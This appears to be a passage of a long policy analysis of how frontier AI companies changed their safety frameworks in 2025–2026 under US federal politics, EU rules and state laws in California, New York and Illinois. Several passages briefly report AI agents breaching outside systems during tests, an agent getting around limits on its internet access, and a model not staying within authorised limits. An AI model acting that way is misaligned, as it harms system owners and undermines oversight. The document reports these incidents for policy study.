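| By June 2026 | Meta | Adds loss of control and weakens its pause commitment | Text: mixed | Not recorded by reviewers |
| August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses some work on Astra, adds monitoring and rates the model Critical | Practice: stricter | Astra's hacking ability |
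| 30 September 2026 | Google | Limits Argon's first release to trusted partners | Practice: stricter | Argon's hacking ability |

Of the 13 changes to policy texts, six were mixed, four were stricter, two were looser, and one made no clear difference. All five changes to practice were stricter, but that count makes the companies look better than it should, because they announce new safeguards and rarely announce cuts, such as the shorter safety reviews reported at OpenAI in spring 2025.

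The rows also differ greatly in importance. Anthropic's new reporting channels for staff do not offset the loss of its pause commitment. Most of the companies' additions concern which dangers to test for and what to publish, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to stop.

### Outside grades

SaferAI, a research non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute uses its indicators in the safety frameworks section of the AI Safety Index. The Index has grades from before and after the political turn. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then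 across areas, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 | D |

The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Three of the five companies in the table certainly had better grades by the end of the administration's first year, and Anthropic rose slightly. Over the next seven months, only xAI's grade fell far. OpenAI's drop may be mostly a matter of rounding. A C+ is worth 2.3, and the institute calls the same 2.28 a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its discussion of the results.

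These grades are poor evidence about the frameworks. The overall score averages six areas, so a whole-letter drop in a company's framework grade would lower it by only about 0.17 points. Meta's grade rose even though reviewers criticised its retreat on pauses. Anthropic received the best framework grade although one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers graded each framework's quality, and a framework can lose an important promise and still be the most detailed in the industry.

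In 2026 the institute also added indicators on major incidents and military use, either of which could lower a company's grade even if its framework had not changed. xAI's fall came after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of minors, and after the company had skipped the survey for the first time. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises developers of open models. A strict panel can still detect change if it stays equally strict, and six of the seven reviewers had served before.

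METR's successive comparisons of the frameworks show when a company added or dropped a provision, though METR does not grade companies. The December 2025 study that scored twelve frameworks covers a single date, so it cannot show a trend.

### Stricter rules or more dangerous models

The changes in practice listed in the table do not necessarily show that the companies became stricter. Under an if-then rule, a more capable model automatically triggers stronger safeguards. As models improve, outsiders would therefore see more filters and tighter access every year, even if the rule and the company's tolerance for risk stayed the same.

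The objection is largely right about Anthropic. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 under the same policy and applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections. The October 2024 version of the policy would have required the same filters and slightly more protection against insiders. Anthropic's decision is still worth something, because it kept the rule when it first became a burden and could instead have judged the model leniently or rewritten the threshold. But Anthropic later described that burden as reasonable, and it gave up its promises for higher levels, which would have been far more demanding.

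The objection is weaker for Google DeepMind's version 3.1. In 2025 the company's framework called for RAND Level 2 security for a model that crossed a misuse threshold, and in 2026 it calls for more security for an identical model. OpenAI's new monitoring is a less certain case. The company said the Hugging Face attack showed that its safety assumptions were too weak, so it may have been correcting a safeguard that was never strong enough for its existing models.

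More capable models also make it harder to call any of these developers stricter overall, because safeguards can grow every year and still fall behind the dangers they are meant to contain. The Future of Life Institute quoted Stuart Russell, one of its reviewers, as arguing that companies had abandoned earlier commitments to release systems only with safeguards that matched their capabilities. Mowshowitz thought the practical decisions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had so far seemed reasonable, but added that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

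## State and European laws that required safety frameworks

Until August 2025, a developer that broke or weakened its own safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a Federal Trade Commission case. The European Union then began to apply its rules for general-purpose models, and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. The largest developers now need a framework regardless of federal policy, and California can penalise a company that does not follow its own framework. But the state laws do not stop a company from weakening its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, which leaves their better-known policies voluntary.

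### What the EU requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must evaluate each model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The duties cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Office can add smaller models.

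Because the Act describes these duties only broadly, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 with more detailed measures. Its Safety and Security Chapter sets out one way to comply for developers of models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that it has done so. Companies that sign the chapter agree to several things:

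- **Thresholds.** They set measurable limits on acceptable risk for each serious danger and explain how the limits guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).
- **Decisions.** They base "go/no-go decisions" on developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) sets this measure beside the companies' own frameworks.
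- **Safeguards.** They reduce risks throughout a model's life and protect it from theft, as the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Treatment* (2025) records.
- **Outside evaluation.** They bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts.

The European code's measure on go/no-go decisions is closer to a pause commitment than anything in the American laws. Anthropic dropped its own implied promise to pause seven months after announcing that it would sign the code, but in Europe it must still decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead. The company sets the threshold and makes the judgement, so the measure's effect depends on how closely the European Commission checks.

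The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did.

### Who signed the code

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic argued that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that flexible standards could leave room for innovation. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

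Meta's refusal came days before the White House published its Action Plan, and Kaplan's complaint resembled Vance's in Paris. But Meta had opposed such rules before the political turn. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta lobbied in 2024 against SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 Meta opposed New York's bill through industry groups.

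The other American frontier developers accepted a European safety code during the turn toward competitiveness, though developers that declined it had to prove compliance another way. xAI's final framework is dated 20 August 2025, 18 days after the EU's duties began. The European deadline may have led xAI to finish it sooner, but the company also still had to produce a final framework under the Seoul pledge.

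### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The federal government's withdrawal from AI safety was therefore one of California's reasons to act.

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Using outside estimates, CSIS counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. The law probably covers more than these, because it counts the computing power used to refine a model after its first training run and applies to companies that have only started training such a model. Anthropic, which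 has no model on the CSIS list, treats itself as covered.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

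The definition excludes publicly available information, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot avoid the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Anthropic took the same approach in its 2023 policy but later abandoned that approach.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and risks from models that only its own staff use. Lawmakers let the company decide how strong each measure should be. The company must review the framework every year and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, it normally sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including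 a failure to follow the company's own framework.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers replaced much of the text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). They also removed a requirement for outside evaluation that industry had strongly opposed. California's legislature had added and then deleted a similar requirement in summer 2025.

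Illinois kept an audit requirement in SB 315, which lawmakers passed in May 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it has met its duties under the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

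Opponents doubted that anyone was ready to audit the companies. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said nothing in an early version of the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then added rules on who could serve. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety. This is a problem when a framework uses words such as "appropriate", which give an auditor little to measure the company against.

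| | EU rules and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | At least 10^25 operations, or chosen by the AI Office | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Largely follows California |
| Revenue above which the framework duty applies | None | $500 million | $500 million | Largely follows California |
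| Outside check | Evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary | Voluntary | Annual audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |

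The Illinois reporting deadline comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. CSIS gives 15 days instead.

Illinois and California also protect employees who report dangers, but New York does not. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates for the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these Illinois requirements as going beyond California's protections.

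### A weakened promise under California law

Suppose a developer called Alder earned $2 billion last year and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Alder promises in its framework that an outside team will attack its biology filters for 30 days before any release, and that it will not release the model until the team fails to break them. The tests are slow, so Alder wants to run them itself.

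1. Alder must keep the promise while it remains in the framework. If it skips the outside test, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or 0.05% of Alder's revenue. The EU's maximum for a company of this size would be $60 million.
2. Alder can rewrite the promise without anyone's approval. The framework still has to cover outside assessment, but a sentence about consulting experts "where appropriate" would probably be enough.
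3. Alder has to decide whether the change is "material", a word the law does not define. It would be hard to call the loss of its main outside test minor.
4. Alder must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If it makes the change on 1 March, it has until 31 March. The law does not clearly stop it from releasing the model on 10 March and explaining itself three weeks later.
5. Alder can give any honest reason, including competition. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.
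6. When it releases the model, Alder has to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Readers could see that there were none.
7. Employees who work on these risks can report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, and Alder may not retaliate.

Alder ends up with a weaker safeguard and has to explain it in public. SB 53 raises b in the condition for keeping a burdensome promise, p × R + b > c, because it makes silent changes riskier. It raises b much less for a promise that a company is willing to drop openly. An Illinois auditor would make it harder for Alder to skip the test in secret, but once Alder had rewritten the promise, the auditor would check the company against the weaker text.

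SB 53 would also have done little about most of the deletions of early 2025, because Google's ban on weapons work and Anthropic's Biden-era pledges were on web pages separate from the companies' safety frameworks.

### Separate documents for regulators

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in a new Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain "our voluntary safety policy" and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

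In the same post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Sixty-seven days later it dropped the pause commitment from the RSP. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but the law apparently did not require it to do either, because it had chosen another document as its Californian framework. The attorney general might argue that the RSP also fits the law's definition of a framework. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to whatever Anthropic publishes, including the RSP.

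OpenAI (2026) published a compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy.

| | Voluntary policy | Document for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapon of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control |
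| Anthropic: meaning of "catastrophic" | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Statutory definitions, such as California's |
| OpenAI: dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapon, manipulation, loss of control |
| OpenAI: size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |

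Anthropic and OpenAI both cover more dangers, and smaller disasters, in the documents they wrote for regulators than in their own safety policies. Anthropic's document includes the nuclear, radiological and cyber risks missing from its 2026 RSP, and OpenAI's includes the manipulation, nuclear and deception risks that its Preparedness Framework does not track. The EU code covers manipulation and the American laws do not, so the code is the most likely reason OpenAI included it.

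Companies' stronger promises about what they will do once a model reaches a risk threshold are mostly in their voluntary policies. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model, but in the legal document it undertakes only not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. The legal document also omits the framework's clause allowing OpenAI to lower its requirements because of a rival, so OpenAI might find that clause harder to use.

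Williams and Freund think the contents of Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly match what California and the EU code already require developers to report, so the reports make up for less of the lost pause commitment than they seem to. The reports do make more information public, because California keeps its summaries of internal risks confidential, while Anthropic publishes its reports with redactions.

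### More cautious wording

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. SB 53 strengthens that incentive because it specifies which subjects a framework must cover but not the standards it must set. Alder could be fined for skipping a 30-day outside test it had promised, while a rival that had promised only to "consider" outside testing could lawfully skip it.

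Parts of OpenAI's legal document fit this worry. The company writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and sets no risk tiers for manipulation. It says the document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements".

There is little evidence that these laws discouraged companies from making specific safety commitments. The frameworks of 2024 and early 2025 were already vague before any of the laws applied. Anthropic did not give legal liability as a reason for rewriting its framework in 2026, and California's fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Any such effect would also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary caution of company lawyers.

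Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the legally required framework may protect ambitious promises, because a company can keep experimenting in the voluntary policy without risking a fine for each goal it misses. But regulators can most easily enforce the required framework, which makes less demanding promises, and the company can drop the others with no legal duty to explain.

### Delays in Brussels and challenges from Washington

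An amendment to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties are separate from the rules on frontier models, but the delay shows that European governments also worry about burdening industry, and the Commission could enforce the remaining rules leniently.

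The federal government poses a more direct threat to the state laws. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. California's legislature had already provided that SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) described the law's obligations as still in effect that July.

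Federal preemption of state laws would not necessarily end the duty to publish a framework. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In March 2025 the company had asked only for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. A federal law like the one OpenAI proposed in 2026 could extend the duty nationwide, but a weaker one could replace it with very little.

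The federal government can also limit SB 53 without an act of Congress. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. An agency such as the Pentagon could therefore set contract terms that release a developer from some of its duties under the law, but only those the terms contradict.

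## Company policy after Washington returned to model testing in 2026

In 2026 the federal government moved partly back towards oversight of frontier models. If the political turn had led developers to soften their safety policies, they would probably have tightened them again when politics shifted. Developers did become more careful in the second half of the year. OpenAI paused training and held back a model, and Anthropic offered outside evaluators desks in its offices. But the companies mostly attributed this to incidents and the growing abilities of their own models, and nearly every federal step was voluntary.

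### What prompted the return

Officials first reacted to models that were strong at hacking. Axios called the testing agreements of May 2026 a "sharp change" for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. By then, Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to trusted partners such as large technology companies and banks (Fortune, 2026).

AI agents then began accessing outside systems during tests. After OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says Meta reported a similar problem. Trump had signed his order on model testing more than five weeks before the attack, so these incidents help explain only the later federal steps.

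### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days of early access to new models, and the final version asked for 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system with three parts:

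- **Classified tests** of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.
- **Early access.** A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose together who else gets the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

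The 30 days come before partners get access, which may be well before the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to banks on 1 October could give it to the government on 1 September and release it publicly the following year.

Trump wrote that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He opened the order by taking credit for cutting his predecessor's rules.

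Biden's 2023 order would have required developers to report to officials on several dangers for any model above a published level of computing power. Under Trump's order, officials can examine the model itself, but only for hacking ability and only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Trump's order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns that the system could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

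Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which required little of them beyond the testing they had already agreed to. Dario Amodei went further, proposing mandatory testing by outsiders and saying governments should be able to block high-risk releases, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). His tests would also have covered biological weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself.

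On 5 June, however, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Many people read it as aimed at Anthropic.

### Two interventions in June

About two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable 5's protections. According to Lau and colleagues, Amodei had refused a request to withdraw both models voluntarily, because he thought a narrow loophole did not justify it. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

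White House officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Anthropic had blocked the loophole and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate how serious such loopholes are. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department could reconsider if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

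Late in June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of American organisations that the White House had vetted. It had not planned the limit but agreed to it because the White House asked. In a leaked memo, Sam Altman wrote that this was not the company's "preferred" way to release a model.

These two cases are the clearest evidence that Washington could change what a developer did, and the changes came within weeks. In both, the government pushed for more caution by deciding who could use particular models. Neither company changed a capability threshold or a pause commitment as a result.

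Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

### The unpublished testing framework

The agencies finished the framework for voluntary tests by their 1 August deadline, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News.

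The government briefed large developers privately on the framework. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way, and pointed out that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open-source models had largely missed the briefing. Vance had warned in Paris that safety rules might serve large incumbents, and the secrecy gave those companies an advantage.

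There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that NIST publish those rules. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and suggested that federally funded research centres assess the tests.

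### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House later listed under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set dates for the layers, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

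| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and make sure the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
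| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the same controls from outside | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor, and oversee repairs | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common method of testing. None of the four layers includes a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back, and the White House commitments of 2023 had the same gap. The accord goes further than those commitments on outside checks, since it calls for an auditor and a board committee. The accord could matter most at Meta, whose safety framework gave the board no power over releases. However, the committee's job is to oversee controls, and it has no stated right to veto a model.

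Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. The White House had not done so by early December.

Trump also signed an order on 29 September telling the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and the Commerce Department's testing centre soon changed its name to match. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead. Trump did not share the fears of AI leaders who warned about losing control of the technology, and he maintained that its development could not be slowed.

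### Bills for mandatory reviews

The bills in Congress went further than the president. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029.

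After the attack on Hugging Face, House members proposed a "kill switch" law that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 23 July 2026).

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

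The bill would turn the voluntary review in Trump's order into something close to the preclearance he had ruled out. It went to two House committees and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. In November, Gottheimer was already talking about what the next Congress could do.

| Date in 2026 | Federal step | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No |
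| June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes, until 30 June |
| Late June | White House request to limit GPT-5.6 | No, but OpenAI complied |
| By 1 August | Framework for classified hacking tests | No |
| 29 September | Accord on Super Intelligence | No |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | No, it coordinates federal agencies |
| 10 November | American AI Security Act | Only if Congress passes it |

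### What the companies changed

OpenAI made the most changes. On 7 August, it announced its concerns about its Astra model's hacking ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

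On 18 August OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework and disclosed a wider pause in training. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, on the newest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them with its own attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

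OpenAI again paused training and other work on its most capable models in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters.

In October OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the new version starts from what people intend and value, since a model that follows instructions literally can miss both. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully behave this way. By 18 November it also required safety cases, the kind of written argument about risk that Google DeepMind already used.

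Anthropic's main change came on 12 September, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He said he had grown more worried about AI's ability to build its successors, and he cited the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, giving the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops. Altman quickly made the same promise. The rest of Amodei's plan depended on rivals and governments, including authoritarian ones.

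Meta's public position was less demanding. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg backed the accord's layers of audits and controls and stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Unlike Amodei, he was endorsing a plan the administration had already accepted.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Trigger the company or press gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Withdraws two models, then blocks a loophole | Law (export controls) |
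| Late June | OpenAI | Limits GPT-5.6 to vetted American organisations | Politics (White House request) |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows work on Astra | The model's hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Discloses a training pause and announces a rewrite of its framework | Incident, and Astra's hacking ability |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Invites outside evaluators and calls for a slower pace | AI's ability to improve itself, and the July incident |
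| September | OpenAI | Promises the same access for evaluators | Amodei's proposal |
| September | OpenAI | Pauses training again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Incident, and internal tests |
| 29 September | Meta, with five others | Signs the accord | Politics (White House accord) |
| November | Anthropic | Delays training its next model | The pace of AI development, with no incident |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Reports that it now requires safety cases | The July incident |

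Only three of these ten changes began with a government action, and two of the three came in June.

### Politics or incidents

The timing of the pauses fits the incidents better than the executive order. OpenAI's first slowdown came 66 days after Trump signed the order and less than four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra. This suggests that the administration had not asked for the delay, since officials would have had good reason to claim credit if they had.

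OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, lists the incident as one of two developments behind the slowdown, the other being Astra's abilities. Both accounts could be true if the company had already planned stronger safeguards and the attack sped up the work.

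On a rival reading, incidents prompted both the companies and the government to act. The attack led to OpenAI's changes and the kill-switch bill, and it influenced Amodei's proposal. Signatories of the accord promised to stop models from entering outside systems, which is what OpenAI's agents had done. The chemical industry set a precedent when it adopted a voluntary code after the Bhopal disaster.

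Politics could still have played a part under that reading. By August every developer knew that the Commerce Department could force a model off the market, and Congress was discussing new powers. A company might have paused partly to make a law less likely. In the earlier formula, p × R + b > c, an incident can raise both p, the chance of regulation, and b, the other benefits of keeping a promise. In the invented example, the promise costs 10, a mandatory rule would cost 100, and the chance of one is 0.05, so keeping the promise is worth only 5. If an attack raises that chance to 0.08 and adds 4 in customers' trust, the total becomes 12 and the company keeps the promise. With only one of those changes, the total would be 8 or 9 and the company would drop the promise. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether politics or reputation had caused it.

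The episode is also a weak test because Washington returned only partway. Trump refused to create a licence and kept arguing against burdensome rules, so a company that had softened its policy because regulation looked unlikely had little reason to reverse that. Anthropic did not restore the pause commitment it had dropped in February. That fits the political explanation, but commercial rivalry explains it equally well, since promising to stop alone was as much of a competitive disadvantage in November as in February. Amodei's proposals relied heavily on getting competitors to slow down together.

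OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the idea that developers are only as cautious as the government wants them to be. The company paused training of some of its most valuable models under an administration that had expressly declined to require such pauses. OpenAI was partly following a rule it had written in April 2025, three months into the political turn.
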